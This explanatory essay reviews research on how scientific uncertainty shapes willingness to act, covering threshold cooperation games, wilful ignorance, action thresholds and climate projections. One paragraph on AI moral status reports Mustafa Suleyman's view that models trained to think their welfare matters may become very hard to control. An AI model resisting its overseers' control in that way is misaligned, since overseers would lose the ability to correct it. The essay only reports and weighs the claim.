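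Support for gay rights could also make people more likely to believe that people are born gay. *Left right disagreement over whether people are born gay* (Suhay, 2016) reports that in 1985 only about 20 percent of Americans believed this, with little difference between liberals and conservatives. In the 1990s, scientists published at least 50 studies suggesting a biological component. By 2000, the share of liberals who believed that people are born gay had more than doubled, while the share of conservatives had hardly changed. Suhay and her co-author Jeremiah Garretson think that liberals accepted the research more readily because it supported a cause they already favoured, which is an example of identity-protective reasoning.

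They also found some evidence for Haider-Markel and Joslyn's view. In a survey that followed the same people from 1992 to 1996, those who considered homosexuality unchangeable in 1993 showed more support for gay rights in 1996 than those who had called it a choice. The survey measured the belief before the support, but it wasn't an experiment, so something else could have caused both. For example, having a brother come out in 1992 might have led someone to adopt the belief first and become more supportive later.

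Suhay and Garretson then ran an experiment on a large, representative sample of Americans, as described in American University's *Elizabeth Suhay's New Research Examines Attitudes on Gay Rights*. They randomly assigned people to read that sexual orientation is biological, that it comes from upbringing and personal choices, or to read nothing. The information changed some people's beliefs about the causes, and the biological version persuaded liberals more easily. But it had no visible effect on support for gay rights policies, moral acceptance of homosexuality or feelings towards gay people.

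The information changed beliefs only somewhat, so a very small effect on attitudes might have gone unnoticed. But if the belief were as important as the survey correlations suggest, at least one of the three measures should have changed. More likely, most people's support never depended much on the scientific premise. Reyna, Wetherell and colleagues found in *Attributions for sexual orientation vs. stereotypes* that the belief that gay people violate important values accounted for much of the link between causal beliefs and discrimination. Biological evidence won't change the mind of someone who objects because he thinks gay people threaten the family.

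The same evidence may even move people in opposite directions. Falomir-Pichastor, Confino and colleagues (2024), in *Perceived Biological Bases of Sexual Orientation and Sexual Prejudice*, gave 118 heterosexual men in Switzerland a text saying either that gay and straight men differ biologically or that they don't. Less religious men had more positive attitudes towards homosexuality if they read that there were differences, while more religious men had more negative attitudes. The researchers suggest that less religious men saw the differences as natural variation and more religious men saw them as a defect. The sample was small, and every participant read one of the two texts, so it is unclear which text changed people's attitudes. The men also rated their religious beliefs at the end, so the text could have influenced those answers too.

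### Animals and AI systems

Evidence about animal minds has had a clearer effect on the law. In 2021, the British government was preparing a law that would recognise vertebrates as sentient, or able to have feelings such as pain or pleasure. A team led by the philosopher Jonathan Birch reviewed more than 300 scientific studies to see whether the law should also cover octopuses, crabs and their relatives. The team used eight criteria, including whether an animal tends its wounds and whether it weighs pain against other things it wants. Hermit crabs, for example, will put up with stronger electric shocks before abandoning a shell they prefer. The review found very strong evidence of sentience in octopuses and strong evidence in true crabs, and the government added both groups to what became the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022.

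The evidence settled which animals the law covers, but not how people may treat them. The act set up a committee to examine whether ministers properly consider animal welfare when they make policy. It didn't ban boiling lobsters alive, and when the government extended the law, it said fishing and restaurants would see no direct impact. A minister can therefore accept that a lobster feels pain and still think that people's interest in eating it matters more.

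People's beliefs about animal minds may also depend on what they want to eat. The psychologist Brock Bastian and colleagues found that people attribute less mind to animals they consider edible. That could simply be because people prefer to eat animals with simpler minds. But in one experiment, people who expected to eat meat in a few minutes attributed less mind to the animal it came from than people who expected to eat fruit, even though the evidence about the animal was the same. In terms of the lobster argument, the meat eaters seem to have adjusted the factual premise to avoid an unwelcome conclusion. This would make it harder for findings on sentience to change what people eat, although it needn't stop a committee from acting on those findings.

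People disagree both about the facts of AI experience and about what to do while those facts are uncertain. For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults in May 2024. The median researcher saw a 1 percent chance that some AI system already had experiences such as pleasure or pain, and the median member of the public saw a 5 percent chance. The median confidence they would need before giving an AI system at least some moral consideration was 65 percent for researchers and 67 percent for the public. The AI company Anthropic acts on a much weaker standard. It says it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status, yet it has banned "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards them, according to Business Standard's *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (October 2026). Mustafa Suleyman, the head of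 AI at Microsoft, argues that AI systems are not conscious, and Dreksler and colleagues quote him calling research on their welfare "premature, and frankly dangerous". He also thinks models will become very hard to control if their training tells them that their welfare matters, TechSpot reported in December 2026. Researchers could test this claim without knowing whether a model feels anything. It is a much better objection to that kind of training than to a ban on cruelty by users, because a company can enforce the ban without telling its models anything about their welfare.

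## Does uncertainty make people less willing to pay a cost for others?

Surveys and message experiments reveal little about what people would give up. Economists and psychologists can measure this more directly by giving people real money and letting them decide how much to spend on preventing a harm. By changing one kind of uncertainty at a time, they can also see which kinds make people pay less.

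### The collective-risk game

The biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues published the best-known game of this type in 2008. Six players receive €40 each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts €0, €2 or €4 into a shared account, and nobody gets a contribution back. If the account contains at least €120 at the end, the players keep whatever they have left. If it contains less, they lose all of it with a probability they know from the start. In the original experiment, the €120 was meant to pay for a newspaper advertisement to help the climate, according to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*.

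A player who contributes a fair share of the target, €20, keeps €20 if the group succeeds. Whether contributing is worthwhile depends on the chance of loss.

| Chance of loss if the group fails | Average left after giving nothing and failing | Left after giving €20 and succeeding | Groups that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €4 | €20 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €36 | €20 | 0 of 10 |

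At 10 percent, everyone does better to give nothing and take the chance. At 50 percent, the two plans are worth the same on average, although a cautious person would prefer the sure €20. At 90 percent, success is worth five times as much as failure, but half the groups still failed.

They failed because each player's best choice depends on the other five. If the others give €100 in total, giving the missing €20 is well worth it. But a player who expects the others to give €120 can keep all of her €40, and a player who expects them to give only €70 can't bring the group to the target even by giving everything. The worst outcome is to fall just short. A group that collects €118 leaves each member with about €20 and a 90 percent chance of losing it, which is worth about €2, or half of what they would have had by giving nothing. *The level of climate-change mitigation depends on how humans assess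 the risk* (Hagel, Milinski and Marotzke, 2017) repeated the 90 percent game with 11 groups. Seven reached the target, and the other four narrowly missed it and lost everything.

People clearly give more when a loss is more likely. But lowering the probability from 90 to 10 percent also cuts the expected loss to a ninth, so the players had less to fear as well as less certainty. To isolate the effect of uncertainty, researchers have to vary how much players know while keeping the expected loss the same.

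### Uncertainty about where the danger begins

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) found that cooperation collapsed when players didn't know how much they had to contribute to prevent a catastrophe, while uncertainty about how much they would lose if it happened had little effect.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, then examined how much uncertainty about the threshold causes this collapse. They recruited 500 students in Magdeburg, Germany, to play in groups of ten. Each student had €11 to spend on poker chips, which stood for cuts in emissions, and another €20 that they could lose but not spend. A student's first ten chips cost 10 cents each and the next ten cost €1 each. Every chip earned each member of the group 5 cents, no matter who bought it. If the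 group bought fewer chips than the threshold, every member lost €15.

With a threshold of 150, each student needs to buy 15 chips, which costs €6. Each goes home with €32.50 if they all do, and with €16 if nobody buys any. In the other versions, after the students had chosen, a computer drew the threshold at random from a range centred on 150.

| Possible thresholds | Expected saving to the buyer from one more €1 chip | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Students who kept their pledges |
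|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | up to €15 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.50 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.75 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.50 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.15 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The second column explains the results. When the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in a range of *R* chips, one more chip within that range lowers the chance of catastrophe by 1/*R*. This saves the buyer an average of €15/*R*. An expensive chip costs €1 and returns 5 cents, so it really costs 95 cents. A selfish student should therefore buy it, as long as the others are buying their share, only if:

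15 / *R* > 0.95, or *R* < 15.8

Ranges of 0 and 10 chips are below this dividing line, while ranges of 20, 30 and 100 are above it. With the range of 10, the six groups that weren't certain to avoid the loss still had at least a 30 percent chance of avoiding it. With the range of 20, every group suffered the catastrophe.

Even at the widest range, each additional €1 chip was worth €2 to the group, because it saved each of the ten students 15 cents and paid each of them 5 cents. But the student who bought it got back only 20 cents. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone gains if everyone cooperates but each person does better by leaving it to the others. With a known threshold, a student whose group is one chip short can save €15 by spending €1, so the main problem is trusting the others to do their part.

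This also explains why uncertainty about the size of the loss matters so little. If the loss is equally likely to be €10 or €20, members of a group that misses the threshold by one chip still lose €15 each on average, and one more chip would have prevented the whole loss.

The average threshold was the same in every version, so a better outlook does not explain why these students gave less. A student facing a range of 100 to 200 could be very worried about losing €15 and still see no point in spending €1 to reduce the chance of that loss by one percentage point. Uncertainty can therefore lower willingness to act without lowering concern.

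More research doesn't necessarily help, either. Narrowing the range from 100 chips to 20 removes four fifths of the uncertainty, but no group avoided the catastrophe in either version. Narrowing it from 20 to 10 made a large difference. The dividing line also depends on the size of the loss. If the loss were €30 instead of €15, the line would double to about 31.6, and selfish students would have reason to cooperate in every version except the widest. A severe enough danger could therefore justify cooperation even if its threshold were very uncertain.

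### Longer games and gradual risks

People in the one-shot chip game can't see whether others are keeping their promises until it is over. *On the Provision of Public Goods* (Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues, 2015) studied uncertain thresholds in a ten-round game like Milinski's. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) repeated it with 240 people at an Australian university. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120, while others knew only that it was between $0 and $240.

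Average contributions fell from $119 to $101, or about 15 percent, when groups didn't know the threshold. Their chance of avoiding catastrophe fell much more, from 90 percent to 42 percent, and the 2015 experiment found a similar gap. This larger fall exaggerates how much less people were willing to pay, because most of it came from the rules. Even a group that gave $120 had only a 50 percent chance when the threshold could be as high as $240.

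Hurlstone and colleagues also calculate that the best amount for a group to give under this uncertainty was about $107, whereas purely selfish players would have given about $11. The groups gave almost the best amount, and about nine times the selfish one. The word "collapse" fits the chip game but not this one. Repeated contact probably helped, although the two games differ in several other ways.

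In two further versions, an unexpected announcement after five rounds narrowed the range. Narrowing it to between $84 and $156 had no clear effect, but narrowing it to between $108 and $132 raised the average group's contributions to $124 and the chance of avoiding catastrophe to 61 percent. The increase in contributions was statistically significant in the second half of the game, but with only ten groups per version, the rise from 42 to 61 percent could be due to chance. Another $2 or so from each player would have made the average group completely safe, but only two of the ten groups reached $132.

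A real danger may grow gradually instead of starting at a threshold. In two other versions of their game, Hagel and colleagues made the risk of loss fall steadily as groups gave more. In one, the risk stayed at 90 percent until a group had given €80, then fell to zero at €120. In the other, it fell from the first euro.

| How the risk fell | Average given by a group | Groups that reached €120 | Average payout per player |
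|---|---|---|---|
| All at once at €120 | €119.80 | 7 of 11 | €12.40 |
| Gradually from €80 | €111.60 | 1 of 11 | €17.40 |
| Gradually from €0 | €87.30 | 0 of 11 | €16.80 |

Players gave less when the risk fell gradually, but they ended up with more money on average, because a group that fell short still got some benefit. A sharp threshold gets people to contribute more, but groups that narrowly miss it lose heavily. Even an uncertain threshold seems better than none, since Hurlstone and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which players cooperated more with an uncertain threshold than with no threshold.

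All these players knew the odds, but people facing a new danger usually don't. The literature review in *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* reports mixed results on whether not knowing the odds makes cooperation harder. In some experiments, groups did worse when they didn't know how likely each possible threshold was, while others found no significant difference. People probably vary a lot in how they respond to unknown odds. *Tolerance to ambiguous uncertainty predicts prosocial behavior* (Vives and FeldmanHall, 2018) found that people who were more comfortable with unknown odds were more willing to cooperate with and trust others at a cost to themselves. Comfort with known odds didn't predict this.

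### Uncertainty as an excuse

In the threshold games, uncertainty lowers the expected return from giving, so selfish players have a good reason to give less. Other experiments suggest that people also use uncertainty as an excuse. Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, asked people to choose between $6 and $5 for themselves. In one version, they knew that a stranger would get $1 if they took $6, and $5 if they took $5. In another version, the stranger's two payments might be swapped, in which case taking $6 was best for both of them. Participants could click a button to find out, at no cost.

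*Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) reports that 44% of participants didn't click to find out whether giving up the dollar would help the stranger, and that people behaved much less generously when they could remain ignorant. Some may have avoided finding out because they would have felt obliged to give up the dollar if they knew it would help. If they simply cared about the stranger, they should have wanted to know. *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Larson and Capra, 2009) confirmed the result in a double-blind version, so participants were probably not mainly trying to impress the experimenters.

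*Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) combined 33,603 decisions from this kind of experiment. About 40 percent of participants avoided information they could easily have obtained, and altruistic choices fell by 15.6 percentage points as a result. If ignorance affected only the choices of those who avoided the information, it changed the choices of about 16 in every 40 of them. The other 24 would presumably have chosen the same way with full information.

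Grossman and Hua point out that inattention, rather than deliberate avoidance, could explain a sizeable share of this ignorance. The proportion of people who stayed ignorant ranged from 16 to 73 percent across 14 studies. It dropped sharply when people had to choose actively between knowing and not knowing, and dropped further when the experiment showed them the information by default. Both lazy participants and those looking for an excuse could respond this way. However, people tend to seek out the same kind of information when knowing it wouldn't oblige them to make a sacrifice, which laziness doesn't explain.

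These results are another problem for the knowledge-deficit model. Some people will prefer not to learn about a finding, even one that is certain and freely available, if they suspect it would oblige them to give something up.

People who do know the odds can still give them more weight when their own money is at stake. Exley (2016), in *Excusing Selfishness in Charitable Giving*, first found the donation to the American Red Cross that each of 100 students valued as much as $10 for themselves. The students then chose between guaranteed payments and lotteries, for themselves or for the charity. A 5 percent risk that the charity would get nothing reduced the value they placed on a lottery for the charity by 8 percent when the alternative was a guaranteed payment to the charity, but by 32 percent when the alternative was money for themselves.

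Suppose Maria values $20 for the Red Cross as much as $10 for herself. We offer her a choice between a 95 percent chance of the $20 donation and some cash for herself. The risk reduces the expected donation by 5 percent, so she should want about $9.50 to give up that chance. If she is like the average student in the experiment, she will give it up for $6.80.

The students tolerated risk more when they stood to benefit. When they had to choose between themselves and the charity, a 50 percent risk lowered the value they placed on lotteries for the charity by about 60 percent, but on lotteries for themselves by only 40 percent. Students who used risk as an excuse in these choices were also more likely to avoid information in a version of the $6 and $5 game. Exley found the same pattern when the money went to another participant instead of a charity.

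These results suggest that raising scientific certainty from 95 to 100 percent could make people more willing to act by removing an excuse not to, even though it barely changes the expected harm. But science rarely reaches 100 percent, and most of the drop in willingness came from introducing any risk at all, so the experiment doesn't show that moving from 95 to 99 percent would make people much more willing to act.

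### When uncertainty makes people more considerate

Kappes, Nussberger and colleagues (2018), in *Uncertainty about the impact of social decisions increases prosocial behavior*, found that some uncertainty makes people more willing to make sacrifices for others. They distinguished outcome uncertainty, which is not knowing whether your choice will harm someone, from impact uncertainty, which is not knowing how badly the harm will affect them. For example, someone with flu who goes to work may not know whether she will infect a colleague (outcome uncertainty), or whether an infected colleague would sneeze for two days or end up in intensive care (impact uncertainty).

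In the first of their seven studies, 833 Americans chose between taking $1 and leaving a stranger 10 cents, or taking 85 cents and leaving the stranger 85 cents. Participants who faced outcome uncertainty, in a hidden-information game like that of Dana and colleagues, made far fewer generous choices (*d* = 0.81). But the researchers counted a choice as generous only if the participant had first asked for the hidden information. Anyone who gave up the 15 cents without asking counted as selfish, which may have made the effect look somewhat larger than it was.

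To create impact uncertainty, the researchers told some participants that the stranger might be poor and need the money for food and rent, might be well off, or might be somewhere in between. These participants were about as generous as those who knew the stranger was poor, and more generous than those who knew the stranger was well off or knew nothing about the stranger's income. People seem to have prepared for the worst case instead of using the uncertainty as an excuse to give less.

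Merely mentioning poverty might have made people more generous, so in a later study Kappes and colleagues told everybody that some recipients were poor. A 50 percent chance that this particular recipient was poor still increased generosity, but a 10 percent chance had no clear effect. Not knowing whether the recipient was an extrovert made no difference, so the uncertainty had to be about something that affected how much the money mattered. People were also no more generous than usual when the instructions mentioned the uncertainty less explicitly.

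The researchers then asked 903 people to imagine having a contagious flu but wanting to go to work. People who read that they might infect either a healthy young colleague or a vulnerable old one were more inclined to stay at home than people who read nothing about their colleagues. This is weaker evidence, because only the first group was reminded that some colleagues might be vulnerable, and nobody actually had to miss work.

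### Which uncertainty matters

Imagine ten farms around a lake. If too much fertiliser runs into the water, toxic algae will spread, but any farmer who uses less will harvest less. If scientists can say only that the limit is between 50 and 150 tonnes a year, a farmer may reasonably doubt that his small cut will make the difference. If he isn't sure that the water from his fields even reaches the lake, he can avoid testing his drains and assume that it doesn't. But if he knows that his fertiliser will make swimmers ill, and is unsure only whether they will get a rash or need hospital treatment, he may think of the hospital and cut back.

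The first two kinds of uncertainty make him less willing to act because he can't be sure his sacrifice will achieve anything. Uncertainty about the swimmers makes him more willing, because he already knows he will harm them and doesn't want to risk harming them badly. In the 2012 threshold game, by contrast, uncertainty about the size of the loss had little effect, probably because the players were thinking mainly about their own money.

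The effect of firmer science on willingness to act therefore depends on which question the science answers. The IPCC has grown more certain that humans are warming the planet, but that doesn't settle whether a driver will prevent any damage by leaving her car at home. She can accept the science completely, worry about warming, and still doubt that her sacrifice is worthwhile. Research that located a dangerous threshold might do more to persuade governments to cooperate, although the threshold games suggest the estimate would have to be very precise.

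Certainty about how badly others will suffer may not make people more willing to help them. In the experiments by Kappes and colleagues, people who knew the stranger was poor were no more generous than those who thought the stranger might be, while those who knew the stranger was well off were less generous. If people behave the same way towards victims of climate change, research confirming the worst case would barely change their willingness to act, and research ruling it out would lower it.

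### From small stakes to real dangers

The exact numbers from these games don't apply to the real world. The stakes in the games are small: a student might lose €15, and a participant who shares fairly gives up 15 cents. Larger stakes could change behaviour in either direction. People might look harder for excuses if generosity cost them a month's pay, but if the possible loss threatened their lives, contributing would be worthwhile even under much greater uncertainty. Hurlstone and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to say what their range of $0 to $240 corresponds to in the climate, where governments are mostly discussing limits of 1.5 to 2 degrees.

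The players also differ from the people who make climate policy. They mostly bear the losses they fail to prevent, whereas much of the damage from today's emissions will fall on people not yet born. Governments answer to voters and industries and can punish free riders by restricting trade, which players in these games can't do. Such experiments change one thing and leave out most of what complicates real life, which is why Hagel and colleagues describe them as a "proof of principle".

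Perhaps the most important omission from threshold games is disagreement about the facts. The experimenter announces the range and everyone believes it. Players can't hire an expert who says the true threshold is much higher, or vote for a politician who says there isn't one. These games mostly test technical uncertainty, and they provide little evidence about how experts' disagreements affect willingness to pay.

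## How certain must one be before acting makes sense?

Experiments show how people respond to uncertainty. To work out how they should respond, we need to compare what protection costs with what it is likely to save.

Suppose a harm would cause a loss *L* and has a probability *p*. Protection costs *C* and prevents a fraction *e* of the loss. Doing nothing has an expected cost of *pL*. Protecting costs *C* plus whatever loss remains, which is *p*(1 − *e*)*L* on average. Protection is therefore the cheaper choice when:

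*C* + *p*(1 − *e*)*L* < *pL*, or *p* > *C* / (*eL*)

The right-hand side is the action threshold. For example, if a flood would cost a town £100 million and a £1 million barrier would prevent half of the damage, the threshold is 1 / (0.5 × 100), or 2 percent.

| Probability of the flood | Expected saving from the barrier | Saving minus cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | £0.5 million | −£0.5 million |
| 2% | £1 million | £0 |
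| 5% | £2.5 million | £1.5 million |
| 95% | £47.5 million | £46.5 million |

If new research raises the probability from 5 to 95 percent, residents have good reason to worry more, but the town should build the barrier either way. If it instead lowers the probability from 5 to 1 percent, the town should drop the project, even though the probability has changed much less.

Greater certainty can still justify doing more. A £30 million wall that prevents 90 percent of the damage is worth building once the probability passes 33 percent, and is a better buy than the barrier once it passes 72.5 percent. The objection that the science is too uncertain may therefore hold for the wall but not for the barrier.

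Doctors reason the same way. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives the example of malaria, which can kill quickly, so doctors may treat it even when it is not very probable. Before starting chemotherapy, they want to be nearly certain the patient has cancer. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, derive a rule for patients who may have another blood clot. Doctors should treat when the risk of a clot exceeds the harm of the treatment divided by the share of clots it prevents. If a drug causes serious bleeding in 2 percent of patients and prevents 80 percent of clots, the threshold is 2.5 percent. For a patient who considers a bleed twice as bad as a clot, the threshold is 5 percent. Two patients with the same risk and the same information can therefore reasonably make different choices.

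Governments can also agree on a probability and disagree about what to do. A country that would bear only a tenth of the loss has a threshold ten times as high, unless it cares about the other countries' losses. Disagreement about how to value the future can matter even more. Damage of $1 million in 300 years is worth about $50,000 today at a discount rate of 1 percent a year, but less than 50 cents at 5 percent (Lewandowsky, Risbey and colleagues, 2014, *Scientific uncertainty and climate change*). The threshold also depends on how well the measure works. If the barrier would prevent only 1 percent of the flood damage, the threshold would be 100 percent, so the town would gain nothing by paying for it even if the flood were certain.

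The formula also assumes that people care only about average costs. If a £100 million flood would bankrupt a town, the town might sensibly pay more than the expected saving, as people do when they insure their homes. Its threshold would then be lower than 2 percent.

### When is the evidence strong enough?

Scientists must decide how much evidence they need before accepting a claim, and the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that this decision is partly moral. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so anyone who accepts or rejects one might be wrong, which philosophers call inductive risk. In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), Rudner compared a drug that might contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with a batch of belt buckles that might be faulty. We should demand stronger evidence that the drug is safe than that the buckles are sound, because a mistake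 about the drug could kill someone.

Jeffrey (1956) replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses, and can instead state a probability and let others decide what to do. We might be sure enough that a batch of polio vaccine is safe to give it to monkeys, but not to children, so no single standard of evidence suits every use. Leaving the decision to others fits the action threshold well, because scientists can estimate *p* without deciding how much a life is worth.

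Rudner had anticipated the reply. He said that a scientist who reports a probability of 90 percent has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 90 percent. This answer is not very convincing, because the scientist can report a rough figure and say how rough it is.

Douglas gave a better answer in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), arguing that scientists make risky judgements long before they have a probability to report. In 1978, toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study of rats given dioxin, an industrial pollutant, for two years. Pathologists re-examined the study's liver slides in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency and in 1990 for the paper industry, and each time counted a different number of tumours. The seven pathologists in the 1990 review disagreed so much that they resorted to majority votes.

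A pathologist who treats borderline growths as harmless will miss some cancers, and regulators may then allow too much dioxin. Treating them as malignant will raise some false alarms, and companies may have to pay for unnecessary precautions. Maine relaxed its rules after the 1990 count. Hiding from the pathologists which rats had received dioxin would have helped, but they could recognise the higher doses from other liver damage.

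Statistical tests involve the same trade-off. A stricter standard produces fewer false alarms but misses more real harms. The Dow study had 50 female rats at each dose, so an extra cancer risk of 1 percent would have meant, on average, half an extra rat with cancer, too few for any test to detect. Larger studies reduce both kinds of error, but Douglas cites a cost of about $3 million for a study with only 200 rats. A study can therefore find no significant effect even when the danger is large enough to justify a cheap precaution.

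Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025), in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?*, object that a significance test only helps scientists decide whether there is a real signal in the data. Scientists also need other kinds of evidence before accepting, for example, that smoking causes cancer. Uygun Tunç and Tunç think that using social values to set the standard would encourage wishful thinking and make it harder for scientists to agree. They have a point, because if one pathologist counted tumours with public health in mind and another with jobs in mind, regulators couldn't compare the results. Pathologists could instead report clear and borderline tumours separately, which would show regulators how much depends on the doubtful cases. This would reduce Douglas's problem but not remove it, since someone would still have to decide what counts as borderline.

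### Do scientists understate the danger?

If scientists put the chance of a flood at 1.5 percent when their evidence supports 3 percent, the town will wrongly reject the barrier. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues argue in *Climate change prediction* (2013) that climate scientists tend to make this kind of mistake. They call it "erring on the side of least drama" and say that scientists demand more evidence for alarming conclusions than for unsurprising ones.

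Much of their evidence concerns sea level. In 2001, the IPCC projected a rise of less than 2 millimetres a year, but from 1993 to 2006 the sea rose by 3.3 millimetres a year. The panel's 2007 report projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by 2100, but this left out rapid changes in the flow of ice from Antarctica and Greenland into the sea, because the available models simulated them poorly. Soon afterwards, some scientists published estimates of up to two metres. The panel's projections also left out the greenhouse gases that thawing permafrost could release, although permafrost contains more than twice as much carbon as the atmosphere.

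Brysse and colleagues blame scientists' overly cautious predictions on the scientific ideal of restraint, reinforced by fear of public attack. In February 1992, NASA scientists warned that an ozone hole might open over the Arctic that spring. The rest of the winter was warmer than expected, and no hole appeared. The Washington Times accused the agency of crying wolf, and a NASA spokesman said it would not issue another press release until it had "a complete story to tell". Jonathan Shanklin, who helped discover the Antarctic ozone hole, told Brysse and colleagues that scientists' best guesses about future climate change were often more severe than what they put in the IPCC's reports.

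Temperature forecasts show much less sign of understatement. Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), checked 17 projections, the earliest from 1970. Ten were consistent with what happened, four predicted too much warming and three too little. When the researchers corrected for wrong assumptions about emissions and other influences on the climate, 14 of the 17 were consistent.

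Even forecasts of sea level have done better than Brysse and colleagues' examples suggest. According to Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on*, the IPCC projected in 1996 that the sea would most likely rise by almost 8 centimetres over 30 years, and it rose by 9. But the panel underestimated the contribution of melting ice sheets by more than 2 centimetres, so it must have overestimated something else by about 1. Ice sheets remain the best evidence for the theory. ICCI's *Without Emissions Cuts, A Real Risk of Extreme Sea-level Rise by 2100* (2026) describes recent research that found models still omit some of the processes involved and may underestimate the rise. Planners of sea defences could reasonably allow for this, but adding the same correction to temperature forecasts would probably make them worse.

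### When uncertainty raises the expected harm

Climate change might turn out better or worse than expected, and if damage grows faster than warming, the bad surprises matter more than the good ones. Yet people often treat uncertainty as a reason to relax, because things might turn out better.

Suppose that damage equals the square of warming in degrees. A certain 3 degrees causes 9 units of damage. An even chance of 1 degree or 5 degrees also averages 3 degrees, but the expected damage is (1 + 25) / 2 = 13. In general:

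expected damage = (average warming)² + variance of warming

The variance measures how far the possible values spread around their average. Here it is 4, which accounts for the difference between 9 and 13.

Lewandowsky and colleagues simulated this with a more realistic range of outcomes. They kept average warming at about 3 degrees and increased the standard deviation from 0.5 to about 2.5, which raised expected damage from 9.27 to 14.83. The chance of more than 5 degrees of warming rose from 0.06 to 14.5 percent. The chance of less than 2 degrees also rose, from about 1 percent to more than 40 percent, but the milder outcomes lowered expected damage by less than the extreme ones raised it.

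Sea walls give a similar result. If planners expect the sea to rise by exactly half a metre, they can keep the risk of flooding constant by raising the walls half a metre. If that estimate has a standard deviation of 0.36 metres, they need to raise the walls by about a metre.

The rule about damage depends on the average staying the same and on damage continuing to accelerate as warming increases. If research only raises the chance of mild warming, it also lowers the average, and expected damage may fall. Damage can also stop accelerating. If a town is completely ruined at 3 degrees, 5 degrees can't make things any worse. Its damage is then 9 at both temperatures, so an even chance of 1 or 5 degrees gives an expected damage of (1 + 9) / 2 = 5, less than the 9 from a certain 3 degrees.

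Lewandowsky and colleagues also conclude that research which reduces uncertainty will reduce the expected damage, which is misleading. If warming of 1 degree and 5 degrees are equally likely, and damage is the square of warming, research will reveal a damage of either 1 or 25, and the average of those is still 13. The research helps by letting people prepare for the warming that will occur.

They extend their argument to disagreement among experts, since wider disagreement means more experts put the risk very high. But if half the experts say there is no risk of disaster and half say the risk is 40 percent, someone who trusts them equally should put it at 20 percent, just as if they all agreed on 20. In this case, disagreement neither raises nor lowers the expected loss, so it is no reason to dismiss the danger.

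In 2009, the economist Martin Weitzman argued that an analysis of climate change could miss most of the danger if it ignores very unlikely outcomes. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance of losing £100 million, and each time the loss doubles, the probability halves. Losses of £100 million, £200 million, £400 million and so on then each add £1 million to the expected loss. The total has no limit, even though the chance of any such loss is only about 2 percent. Statisticians call this kind of distribution fat-tailed, and Weitzman argued that the losses from climate change may follow one.

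William Nordhaus, another economist, replied that Weitzman's result holds only under special assumptions, including that people would pay an unlimited amount to avoid a small chance of losing nearly everything. Asteroids and engineered diseases might have fat tails too, and society can't spend everything it has on each of them. In practice, losses have a ceiling. If the doubling in the example stops after ten steps, the expected loss is £11 million, which the town can compare with the cost of protection. If it stops after twenty, the expected loss is £21 million. Weitzman's critics are right that the expected loss is finite, but its size depends heavily on where the doubling stops, which an analyst may have to guess.

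### Acting now or waiting to learn more

The action threshold treats the decision as a single choice between acting and not acting. If better information is coming, waiting for it is a third option. In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that when an action can't be undone, keeping the choice open is valuable, even to someone who cares only about the average outcome.

Suppose a company can make a profit of £20 million by draining a wetland. There is a 30 percent chance that the wetland protects a nearby city from floods that would cost £60 million. A survey will settle the question within a year, but waiting a year would reduce the profit to £19 million.

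| Government's decision | Expected benefit |
|---|---|
| Allow draining now | 20 − 0.3 × 60 = £2 million |
| Ban draining permanently | £0 |
| Ban it for a year, then follow the survey | 0.7 × 19 = £13.3 million |

A permanent ban makes sense only if the probability of harm is above 33 percent. A one-year ban is the best choice above about 2.4 percent, because it costs little and prevents an irreversible mistake. The case for early precautions is therefore stronger when the damage would be irreversible.

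When spending can't be reversed, there is more reason to wait for better evidence. Suppose a town is considering a £30 million sea wall that would prevent a loss of £100 million. There is a 40 percent chance that the land is sinking and the wall is needed, and a survey will settle this within a year. Building now is worth 0.4 × 100 − 30 = £10 million on average. If the town waits and the land turns out to be sinking, storms will cause £5 million of the damage before the wall is finished, so waiting is worth 0.4 × (95 − 30) = £26 million on average. The town should therefore wait, even though 40 percent is above the ordinary threshold of 30 percent, which is the wall's cost divided by the loss it would prevent. It should build immediately only if the probability is above about 86 percent. If storms would cause £50 million of damage during the delay, that threshold drops to 37.5 percent.

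Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck later developed this reasoning for business investments, and Pindyck applied both effects to climate policy. Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for centuries, which favours early cuts in emissions, but nobody can recover the money spent on a power station, which favours delay. We can't tell from theory alone which effect is stronger, because that depends on how much damage a delay would cause and how much people would learn during it.

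Governments that wait for more certainty before acting may not learn much. Lewandowsky, Ballard and Pancost (2015), in *Uncertainty as knowledge*, note that for more than three decades, scientists thought a doubling of carbon dioxide would probably warm the planet by between 1.5 and 4.5 degrees. The IPCC raised the lower end to 2 degrees in 2007, then returned it to 1.5. It narrowed the range substantially only in 2021, to between 2.5 and 4 degrees. A government that had decided in the 1980s to wait for a more precise figure would have waited about 40 years, while emissions continued. Research can still be worth funding, since a better forecast helps people build sea walls of the right height whether the news is good or bad.

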